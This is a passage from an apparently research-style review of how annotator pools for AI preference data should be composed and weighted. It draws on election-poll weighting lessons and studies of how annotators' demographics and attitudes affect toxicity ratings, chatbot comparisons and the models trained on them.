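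Andrew Mercer, who co-wrote Pew's report, replied that many researchers had wrongly concluded from the Xbox study that MRP could repair any sample. He thought the study's success also depended on having powerful variables such as party, and population figures for them. Gelman thought the two of them agreed, and their positions are compatible. MRP can make good use of a variable only if the survey recorded it and its population distribution is known.

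### Lessons from election polls

Three American presidential elections show how hard it is to know in advance which weighting variables will be enough. In 2016, many state polls underestimated support for Donald Trump. People with more education are more likely to answer surveys, and many state polls did not correct for this. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, investigated and reported in its *2016 Election Polling Report* (2017) that national pollsters were nearly twice as likely as state pollsters to adjust for education.

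Polls had included too many graduates for years. In Pew Research Center's *Political polls and the 2016 election* (2017), Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the review, explains that this had not mattered in 2012 because the least and most educated voters had voted in roughly the same way. In 2016, education was closely related to the vote, so the same imbalance biased the polls. PolitiFact reported that the director of the University of New Hampshire's poll said education "had never been an issue". When he weighted his 2016 data by education after the election, the results became accurate. Elsewhere, education was not the only source of error, since many voters in the decisive states also settled on Trump in the last week.

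By 2020 most pollsters had corrected the mistake of not adjusting for education. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2021), in AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 92% of the 317 late state polls that described their weighting had adjusted for it. Yet the national polls had their largest error in 40 years and overstated Joe Biden's lead by an average of 3.9 points.

The task force could not establish why. When it reweighted poll data to match the actual result, the demographic make-up of the samples barely changed, so missing demographic groups were not the main problem. Weighting to reasonable targets for party and 2016 vote did not fully remove the error either. The Republicans who answered polls may have been less loyal to Trump than those who refused, in which case a poll could contain the right number of Republicans and still be wrong. To test this, researchers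 would need to know how the people who refused had voted.

Before the 2024 election, more pollsters began weighting on recalled vote, whom people say they voted for last time. Nate Cohn of *The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Polling decision leads to two distinct stories of election* (2024), described "two parallel universes of political polling". In one, Kamala Harris led narrowly nationally and had an edge in the northern battleground states. In the other, she had a clear national lead but the battlegrounds were very close. Cohn attributed the difference almost entirely to whether a pollster weighted on recalled vote.

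AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that polls in the last two weeks of the campaign missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. They still overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points. The task force also took the original data from a number of polls and reweighted it all the same way. Without weights, those samples overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points. Demographic weights reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding respondents' 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although some samples lacked that information.

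These figures support weighting by recalled vote, but the review recommends doing so with care. People misremember or misreport how they voted. Weighting to the last election assumes that the electorate has stayed much the same, but in 2024 many people who had not voted in 2020 turned out, and they leaned Republican. Some firms did equally well without using recalled vote. AAPOR concluded that no single method guaranteed accuracy, and that the small advantage of polls weighted by party might come from other things those pollsters did.

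The typical spread between polls in the battleground states also narrowed, from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. AAPOR found no sign that pollsters had adjusted their results to match their competitors', and attributed the narrower spread mainly to pollsters' use of similar variables and methods. It warned that polls with similar designs can share blind spots.

### From polls to preference data

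The two-part rule applies directly to annotator pools, as do the drawbacks of uneven weights and the limited value of a larger sample. The choice of variables also matters more than the choice of weighting method here, so developers have to ask annotators about any characteristic they might want to weight by while collecting the data, because they can't weight by it later if they didn't record it.

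The problem Pew had with personal finances is larger in a preference dataset, because one set of weights has to work for thousands of prompts rather than the 40 or 90 questions a survey may have. Weighting by religiosity might reduce bias on prompts about assisted dying but only add noise on prompts about spreadsheets. For surveys with many questions, Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting only the questions where doing so lowers the estimated total error. A developer could apply the same rule to prompt topics.

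Education became an important weighting variable between two elections, although the mix of people answering polls changed little. An imbalance in an annotator pool may likewise be harmless until opinions shift or users start asking about something new, which is a reason to recheck the pool's design from time to time. The agreement among polls in 2024 suggests that even if two developers stratify by the same variables and obtain similar reward models, both pools may be missing the same people.

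MRP is harder to transfer because it needs enough answers to each question to fit a model, and in datasets such as PRISM only one annotator judged each prompt. An analyst would have to group similar prompts, or build a single model that takes both the prompt and the annotator's characteristics as inputs. Getting the population figures is another obstacle. The Xbox study relied on an unusually large survey that recorded party, ideology and past vote together.

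Some of the pollsters' difficulties don't arise for annotator pools. Election pollsters have to predict who will vote, and misjudged turnout explains part of the remaining error in 2024. A developer who wants to represent all adults doesn't have to make that prediction.

Pollsters have two advantages that developers lack. First, they can use past votes, which are closely related to the next vote and whose true totals are public. AAPOR notes that other kinds of polling cannot be tuned as finely, and developers have nothing comparable to past votes for judgements of chatbot answers. Second, pollsters can check their estimates against the election result. Similarly, Pew could measure the 6 points of bias that its best procedure left only because government surveys supplied the right answers to 24 questions. Developers have no such benchmark for preference pairs, because no official record shows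 what share of a country's adults would prefer one reply to a grieving user over another.

A developer could learn something by paying for a random sample of the population to judge the same answers and comparing the results with the pool's. But even a carefully drawn sample includes only the people who agree to take part, and Wang and colleagues report that response rates in American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

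Without a benchmark, the developer can still check each part of the rule separately. They can compare the pool with population statistics to see which groups are over- or under-represented, and compare the groups' choices on the same prompts to see whether a characteristic is related to the judgements, at least among the people who signed up.

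## Which characteristics of annotators predict their judgements?

A stratification variable can correct a pool only if the groups it separates judge answers differently. Researchers have tested dozens of demographic and attitudinal characteristics for such differences. In most of these tests, people rated one text at a time for toxic or offensive language, and in far fewer they chose between chatbot answers. Many papers emphasise whether an effect is statistically significant, but with tens of thousands of ratings even a tiny difference is significant, so a designer needs to know how large the effect is.

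### Age, politics and ethnicity in chatbot comparisons

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, the largest of these studies to use chatbot conversations. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models. All three authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research, and all the participants came through it. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that it matters who takes part.

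Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model overall, or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities such as reasoning and communication style. Prolific recruited for 22 strata, each defined by one age band, ethnic group or political affiliation within one country. These strata overlap, unlike cells, so a Hispanic Democrat under 35 belonged to three of them and could take part once for each.

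To separate the effects of the three characteristics, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model. Model A's advantage over model B, for a given participant, is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (d_A − d_B)

d_A = u_A(age group) + u_A(ethnic group) + u_A(political group)

Here θ_A is model A's general skill, and each u measures how much more or less one of the participant's groups likes model A than people do on average. The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^η, ν and e^(−η), where ν reflects how readily people declare ties. As in MRP, adjustments for groups with little data stay close to zero.

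The last step weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population, w:

θ_A(population) = θ_A + (1/√3) × (Σ w·u_A over age groups + Σ w·u_A over ethnic groups + Σ w·u_A over political groups)

The formula adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so, like raking, it needs only the separate distribution of each. For the same reason, it misses any preference specific to a combination of these traits, such as one shared only by older Republicans. The paper describes all the weights as census data, although neither country's census records party affiliation.

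Age made the most difference to how the models ranked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did best with older participants.

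Ranks can exaggerate small differences, however. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. People also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked about different things. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, where political disagreements would rarely come up.

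Age was also compared with only two other characteristics in the model, which did not include sex, education, income or religion. The researchers themselves suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status.

### Beliefs and ratings of harmful language

Earlier studies looked more closely at what annotators believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked politically diverse participants about racist beliefs, free speech and political leaning, among other things, and had them rate social media posts for toxicity. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic.

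The same beliefs were associated with lower ratings for one kind of post and higher ratings for another. If an analyst pooled the two kinds, the effects would partly cancel out, and conservatism could seem almost unrelated to the ratings.

A broad political label can also combine attitudes that predict opposite judgements, so weighting annotators by party would not separate the people who hold them. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), annotators filled in psychological questionnaires before judging whether posts were sexist. Those with stronger right-wing authoritarian attitudes labelled more posts as sexist, while those who favoured hierarchy between social groups, or who held "neosexist" attitudes (roughly, resentment of efforts towards equality for women), labelled fewer.

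Two datasets from 2023 made it easier to compare demographic groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced one of them, POPQUORN, which contains 45,000 annotations by nearly 1,500 people on four tasks, including rating how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are. The paper concludes that annotators' backgrounds influenced their decisions on all four tasks. Prolific supported this study too.

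The other, DICES, concerns chatbots directly. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents it as a way to study how different populations perceive the safety of a chatbot's answers. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger of its two parts contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe. Each reply received 72 judgements on average, whereas most datasets of this kind have fewer than ten ratings per text. This is enough for researchers to see whether groups disagree about a particular reply.

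*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined texts on which annotators split into opposing camps. The split was related to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except the one from *Annotators with Attitudes*, with African American annotators standing out.

### How much of the variation do these characteristics explain?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the size of such effects in ten datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that predicts ratings from annotators' recorded characteristics and allows each text its own average. This splits the variance in ratings into a part associated with the annotator's characteristics, a part associated with the text, and a remainder.

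The table shows six of the datasets, along with a survey question about voting that Hu and Collier used for comparison. The last column gives the characteristics' share of the variance that the text does not explain. This figure is more relevant here because an annotator's characteristics cannot explain why one post is nastier than another.

| What people judged | Characteristics recorded | Share explained by characteristics | Share explained by the text | Characteristics' share of the rest |
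|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (*Annotators with Attitudes*) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 57% | 10% |
| Toxicity (a larger dataset from 2021) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24% | 14% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 29% | 4% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 44% | 2.5% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 20% | 11% |
| Social acceptability of actions | Demographics | 0.5% | 51% | 1% |
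| Vote for president, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | n/a | 71.9% |

Voting was very predictable, far more so than anything else, because American politics is polarised. Demographics alone explained more about irony ratings from annotators in five countries than demographics and attitudes together explained in *Annotators with Attitudes*. But the datasets differ in task as well as in the variables recorded, so they don't allow a clean comparison of demographics with attitudes.

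Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it ignores combinations of characteristics and assumes that each characteristic has the same effect on every text. It therefore misses reversals like the one between anti-Black posts and African American English.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to how well a trait predicts judgements. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated how harmful various prompts were. Of 13 demographic and psychological traits, 10 were statistically significant predictors of the ratings, but together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much any trait could explain.

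*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed judgements of whether tweets were sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. Gender and age had no significant effect, but ethnicity and region did. For annotators from Africa, the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group labelled a tweet sexist half the time, annotators from Africa would do so about 6% of the time. A difference between groups can evidently be very large and still account for little of the total variance.

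### Why a weak predictor can still matter

Suppose that a target population is half group A and half group B, and that 60% of A and 40% of B prefer answer 1. Someone who guesses a person's preference from their group will be right 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. But the difference between the groups is easy to establish with 1,000 people from each, because the margin of error on the 20-point gap is then about four points.

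The same numbers can be used to calculate the share of variance that group membership explains. A yes-or-no choice with an average of 50% has a variance of 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 4% of the total. In general, for two groups of equal size whose combined average is 50%, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between their averages, which here is 0.2² = 0.04.

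| Preference for answer 1 (A / B) | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses about individuals | Error if A is 80% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 1% | 55% | 3 points |
| 60% / 40% | 4% | 60% | 6 points |
| 75% / 25% | 25% | 75% | 15 points |
| 90% / 10% | 64% | 90% | 24 points |

The last column is the relevant one for training. In the second row, 56% of a pool that is 80% A prefer answer 1, instead of 50%. With a strong push (β = 10), the model's share of outputs giving answer 1 would rise from 50% to 92%. A characteristic that explains 4% of the variance can therefore determine which answer the model usually gives to a closely divided question.

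This is possible because weighting needs only the average judgement of each group, and personal differences within a group largely cancel out in that average. Drawing conclusions about a particular person from their group's average is a separate step and often a mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) notes that group membership can still be useful as a base rate, a first estimate for someone about whom nothing else is known.

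The figures in Hu and Collier's table combine several characteristics and mostly concern five-point ratings, so they cannot be converted directly into gaps like these. Although the figures are small, they do not rule out differences that would matter in training, especially if those differences are concentrated on a few texts.

### Predicting one person's judgements

Some researchers have tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own ratings. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

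Adding layers for demographic groups brought no significant improvement. Layers for randomly shuffled groups did about as well. For men, the model scored 67.66 out of 100 with real gender groups and 67.63 with random ones. Demographics therefore added little once the model had learned from a person's past judgements. The groups may still have differed on average, because the layers for individual annotators would already reflect any such difference.

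In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict how an annotator would rate a text, given the annotator's age, gender, race and education. The training data were ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 Americans.

Demographics improved predictions of how annotators in the training data would judge new texts, but an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. Most of the gain from demographics came from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, so the model seemed to be using the combination to identify individuals. Demographics made almost no difference to predictions for annotators who were absent from the training data.

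If these groups had differed greatly across all kinds of texts, the model should have been able to use those differences to predict new annotators' labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large, general demographic differences on the five tasks. It is weaker evidence against moderate differences, because the score counts only whether the model's best guess is right. If 70% of one group and 55% of another choose the same label, the best guess is the same for both. Knowing the group then doesn't improve the score, although the 15-point gap would still affect a weighted average.

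Other researchers have had more success with demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a network that sends each judgement to different sub-networks depending on the annotator's demographics. It did best on datasets where annotators disagreed a lot. On toxicity ratings, its predictions were closer to the annotators' ratings than those of all the other models it was compared with, for every demographic group.

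But the network also received an identifier for each annotator, and at least 85% of the annotators overlapped between training and testing in four of the five datasets. The overlap was 40% in the fifth, the toxicity data. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) argues that rich combinations of characteristics contribute substantially even where single ones do not. *Beyond Demographics* had also tried combinations of four characteristics, without much success on new people, so it remains unclear whether combinations help.

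Demographics do not predict people's stated values very precisely either. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict answers to 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family, trust and happiness. The model received 11 characteristics of each respondent, including country, age, education, income and religion. It chose the right answer 48.6% of the time on combinations of characteristics it had not seen in training.

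Most of the questions had four options, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, and always giving the most common answer would do better. The test was also easier than predicting a whole population's answers, because the researchers removed cases in which people with identical characteristics answered differently. About two thirds of the respondents had a combination of characteristics that nobody else shared, so no such disagreement could arise for them. Accuracy was lowest on the questions where opinion was most divided (a correlation of −0.86), which are also the questions where the mix of annotators matters most.

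### Values inferred from earlier judgements

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) directly compares how well demographics and values predict annotators' ratings. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short "value profile", with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then used the profile to predict the same person's other ratings.

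The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person reduced the prediction loss, which is the same kind of logarithmic loss used to train reward models. Unlike a count of correct guesses, this loss reflects a change in the predicted probabilities even when the most likely rating stays the same.

Value profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, where political affiliation predicted answers well. In the other four, even all the demographic variables together generally improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Two of the datasets were small and gave noisy results, including PRISM, the only one with choices between chatbot answers.

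Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters, each with one shared profile. In DICES, two clusters, one tolerant of offensive language and one sensitive to it, preserved about 60% of the useful information in people's individual ratings. When the researchers used four clusters, each demographic group was divided among them in nearly the same proportions. Balancing the DICES raters by country or gender would therefore do little to correct an excess of sensitive raters.

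In OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives. The survey had recorded respondents' politics, but the model had not received this information.

When the researchers grouped people by a single recorded characteristic, the most informative characteristic was country for DICES, religiosity for a hate speech dataset and political ideology for OpinionQA. The paper calls all three demographic, but religiosity and ideology are attitudes.

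Profiles have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the person's own judgements on the same task. *Who and What?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for toxicity ratings. The only annotator characteristics whose effects held in every split of the data were whether annotators thought it was fine to see the particular post and whether they thought someone should remove it. These predict toxicity ratings well because judging either is almost the same as judging toxicity. They can't be used for weighting, since no survey shows how a whole population would answer them for every post.

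General attitudes such as religiosity lie between these extremes, and surveys do measure them in whole populations.

### The best predictor depends on the content

Demographic groups hardly differ on some questions. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 2,262 everyday dilemmas from 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each dilemma, either choosing between two actions or marking them as about equally good.

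Every dilemma related to one of four traits: empathy, assertiveness, emotion regulation or impulsiveness. American and English raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time and the assertive action 49% of the time. They differed by four percentage points on emotion regulation and two on impulsiveness. Men and women were within two points of each other on every trait. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

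These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups could disagree in opposite directions on individual dilemmas and still have similar averages. The published breakdown covers only nationality, age and gender, so religious or political groups may have differed. Still, the ten raters were closely divided on many of the dilemmas, and those three variables explain little of that division.

Where groups differ, the characteristic that best separates them varies by task. The table lists the strongest of the predictors that researchers tested in each case. For the datasets that Xu and colleagues analysed, this is the characteristic with the largest coefficient in a regression on demographics.

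| What people judged | Strongest predictor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chatbot conversations | Age | Petrova and colleagues |
| Toxicity of social media posts | Age | Xu and colleagues |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Age | Xu and colleagues |
| Politeness of emails | Race | Xu and colleagues |
| Safety of chatbot answers (DICES, 350 conversations) | Race | Xu and colleagues |
| Safety of chatbot answers (DICES, 990 conversations) | Country | Sorensen and colleagues |
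| American survey questions | Political ideology | Sorensen and colleagues |

The two DICES results show that which characteristics predict judgements also depends on who takes part. All the raters in the smaller set were American, so country could not emerge as a predictor. In the larger set, which included raters from India, country was the most informative single characteristic. A variable that is the same for everyone in a pool will appear irrelevant in that pool's data, even if it predicts judgements in the target population.

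Differences also tend to be larger when the content concerns the annotators' own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which LGBTQ annotators rated homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators did. They suggest that demographics helped so little on their own toxicity dataset partly because it covered toxicity in general. If so, sexual orientation could predict judgements poorly across a whole dataset but well for the few comments about gay people.

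## What changes when a model is trained on one group's judgements instead of another's?

Differences between annotator groups' judgements may not carry over to the model trained on them. The most direct test is to train two copies of one model, each on a different group's judgements, and compare the results. Rebalancing a pool replaces only some of its annotators, so the difference between the copies is a rough upper limit on how much rebalancing the same two groups could change the model.

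### Early experiments with toxicity classifiers

Researchers first studied this question with classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as toxic and not toxic. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix.

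Women rated the comments slightly less toxic than men did (by 0.043 points on a five-level scale) and agreed with one another slightly less. But classifiers trained on women's ratings performed almost the same as those trained on men's. Both caught a larger share of the comments that men considered toxic than of those that women did. The figures were 46% and 42% for the classifiers trained on men's ratings, and 47% and 43% for those trained on women's. The classifiers only counted words and two-word phrases, so they may have missed subtler differences between the sexes.

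Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a single model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment. The user then chooses the make-up of a simulated jury, such as six men and six women. The model draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions.

Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for this system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's mix would have produced. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The different mix of jurors may not explain all of these changes, because the system also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

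### Chatbots trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind on models that write answers. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five prompt-answer pairs drawn at random from a set of 1,761. For each pair, they marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotyped about gender.

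All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. The raters therefore saw answers that differed on points where people might disagree, which is often not the case in ordinary preference data.

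A regression on age, sex, politics, ethnicity and country showed several differences between groups. The paper reports them as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but these are changes in odds, so the table below also gives them as shares of raters who agreed.

For three of these contrasts, the researchers then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present or absent. The last column of the table gives the score for the first group's model minus the score for the second's, averaged across the seven models.

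| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio in the ratings | First group's share if the second group's is 50% | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% | +0.035 |
| Conservatives / liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% | −0.049 |
| Black / White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% | −0.046 |

GPT-4o-mini detected emotional awareness in about five more answers per hundred from models trained on liberals' ratings than from models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' judgements was almost the same. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the sexes. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised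 that score by only 0.083, so the political and racial gaps, at 0.049 and 0.046, are each more than half that size.

Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, although a designer might well have stratified by country first. Seven of the regression's 70 demographic coefficients were statistically significant. Chance would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold, but all seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance would produce fewer than one that low. Most of these seven differences are therefore probably real.

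The gaps between models trained on different groups' ratings did not carry over from one quality to the other. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed no significant difference in emotional awareness, and models trained on the political and ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness showed none in toxicity. Yet training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised models' emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness did. The group differences may also have carried over, but by too little to detect.

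### Why the ratings and the models point in opposite directions

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Both results are possible because DPO learns from comparisons between answers. If conservatives gave every answer one point more than liberals did, both answers in each training pair would gain a point and the preferred one would stay the same. The regression measures how generously a group rates overall, but the training pairs don't include that information. Two groups' models can differ only if the groups rank the answers differently, or if one group ranks them less consistently.

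Each participant rated only five randomly drawn answers, so two answers to the same prompt would usually have had different raters. One answer could score higher than another merely because its rater was more lenient.

The scores also depend on the choice of judge. A higher score means that GPT-4o-mini rated a model's answers as more emotionally aware, and its ratings may follow standards closer to those of the liberal and White participants. Black users might find the models trained on Black participants' ratings better. Testing this would have required people from each group to compare the two models' answers.

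Two human experts checked the automatic scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time. With so few answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Random scoring errors would largely cancel out when comparing two models, but a consistent bias towards one group's style would not.

Answer length could produce such a leaning. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer answers than models without that training (71 characters longer in the first reply), and that length predicted how much people liked a model. The differences between models shrank substantially after adjustment for length. If one group in Ali and colleagues' experiment favoured longer answers, its model may have learned to write more, and a longer reply has more room for a sympathetic phrase. The published comparison of the groups' models does not adjust for length.

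### How much of the difference is due to the group?

People within each group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. These models therefore learned from an average of very mixed opinions, and calling one of them "the women's model" would wrongly suggest that it reflects a view women share.

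When a group's members disagree, their average can still be meaningful, but it depends more on which members took part. Only 138 participants were Black, so that group's model learned from at most 690 ratings, and the White group's training set was the same size. The conservative group had 208 people. A new sample of the same size could have produced a noticeably different model.

The reported p-values, which range from 0.001 to 0.010, don't account for this uncertainty because they come from pooling the results of seven models that all learned from the same people. They are good evidence that an eighth model trained on these ratings would show a similar gap, but much weaker evidence about ratings from new participants. One could check this by splitting the participants at random many times, training a model on each half, and counting how often the two models differ by 0.05. Orlikowski and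 colleagues used shuffled groups for this purpose in their prediction experiment, but Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

The groups in each comparison also differ in more than the characteristic that defines them. Liberals and conservatives may differ in age, sex or religion, and if most of the Black participants were American, the ethnic comparison is partly a comparison between countries. The regression on ratings adjusts for the characteristics the survey recorded, but the training experiment only equalised the number of ratings.

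A developer who recruits more conservatives will get their other characteristics too, so the combined effect is the relevant one for predicting how the model will change. But not knowing which characteristic produced the effect is a serious problem when choosing a stratification variable. If religiosity produced the difference between the liberals' and conservatives' models, balancing a pool by politics would correct for it only to the extent that religiosity and politics are correlated.

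The setting probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary use, since the prompts were all about gender and often hostile. All seven models either lacked safety training or had their refusals removed, which leaves more room for toxicity to rise or fall than in a commercial chatbot. They were also weak by current standards. Before the experiment, two of the seven scored no better than guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

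The experiment is reasonable evidence that the choice of annotators can shift a model's behaviour by a few points on the quality they rated. It doesn't establish which characteristic of the annotators caused the shift, or whether members of a group would prefer the model trained on their ratings.

### Does a group's own model fit it best?

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained on a group's judgements of fairness reflects that group. Participants saw two nearly identical comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. They decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and they guessed how the average American would answer.

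The researchers chose 1,500 pairs of comments on which people in an earlier study had disagreed most. A thousand annotators, half from Prolific and half from Mechanical Turk, judged 20 pairs each. The table gives the odds of saying that unequal treatment would not be unfair, relative to a comparison group.

| Annotators | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
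| Aged 38 and over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If half of graduates accepted unequal treatment of two comments, about 44% of people with only a high school education would. Sex and race had no significant effect on people's own opinions. According to the table, older annotators were more likely than younger ones to want equal treatment, but the paper's text reports the reverse.

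Independents favoured equal treatment more strongly than either Democrats or Republicans did, so a pool balanced on a single left-to-right scale, which places Independents between the two parties, would represent them poorly. Recording party as separate categories avoids that problem.

Lerner and colleagues then used BERT, an early language model from Google, to train classifiers that predict the answers. They added the data from the earlier study, which mostly recorded guesses about the average American, so the classifiers predict those guesses rather than people's own opinions. They trained one classifier on each group's answers and another on everyone's. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two possible labels, so random guessing would score 50. Most have a margin of error of one or two points.

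| Group whose answers the model predicts | Trained on that group | Best model trained on another group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Men | 59.8 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Non-White | 55.6 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| White | 66.5 | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| Under 38 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| 38 and over | 59.1 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Democrats | 57.7 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Independents | 62.2 | 63.9 | 66.9 |
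| Republicans | 58.9 | 58.8 | 60.3 |

The model trained on a group's own judgements was the best predictor for only two of the nine groups, White annotators and those under 38. For the younger group, its lead over the model trained on everyone was within the margin of error. The model trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators' judgements better than the model trained on non-White annotators did.

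The amount of data may be part of the explanation, since the model trained on everyone had the most examples. But it can't explain the result for age. By the paper's count, about five in six annotators were 38 or over, yet the model trained on the younger group predicted the older annotators' answers better than the model trained on the older group did.

Differences in how consistently each group labels could produce this pattern. Suppose the most common label for each pair of comments is the same in groups A and B, but 90% of A's members choose it and only 60% of B's do. A model that always predicts this label will match A's answers 90% of the time and B's 60% of the time, whichever group trained it. A model trained on B's answers can't exceed those rates and will probably fall short of them, because B's noisier answers make the label harder to learn. Binns and colleagues' result fits this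 account, since the women in their data agreed with one another slightly less than the men did. Lerner and colleagues mention disagreement within groups as one possible cause but leave the question open.

The experiment may also understate the differences between groups. All the annotators were guessing the opinion of an average American, which could make the groups' answers more alike than their own opinions. But annotators' own answers usually matched their guesses, 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ people and 90% among people over 67.

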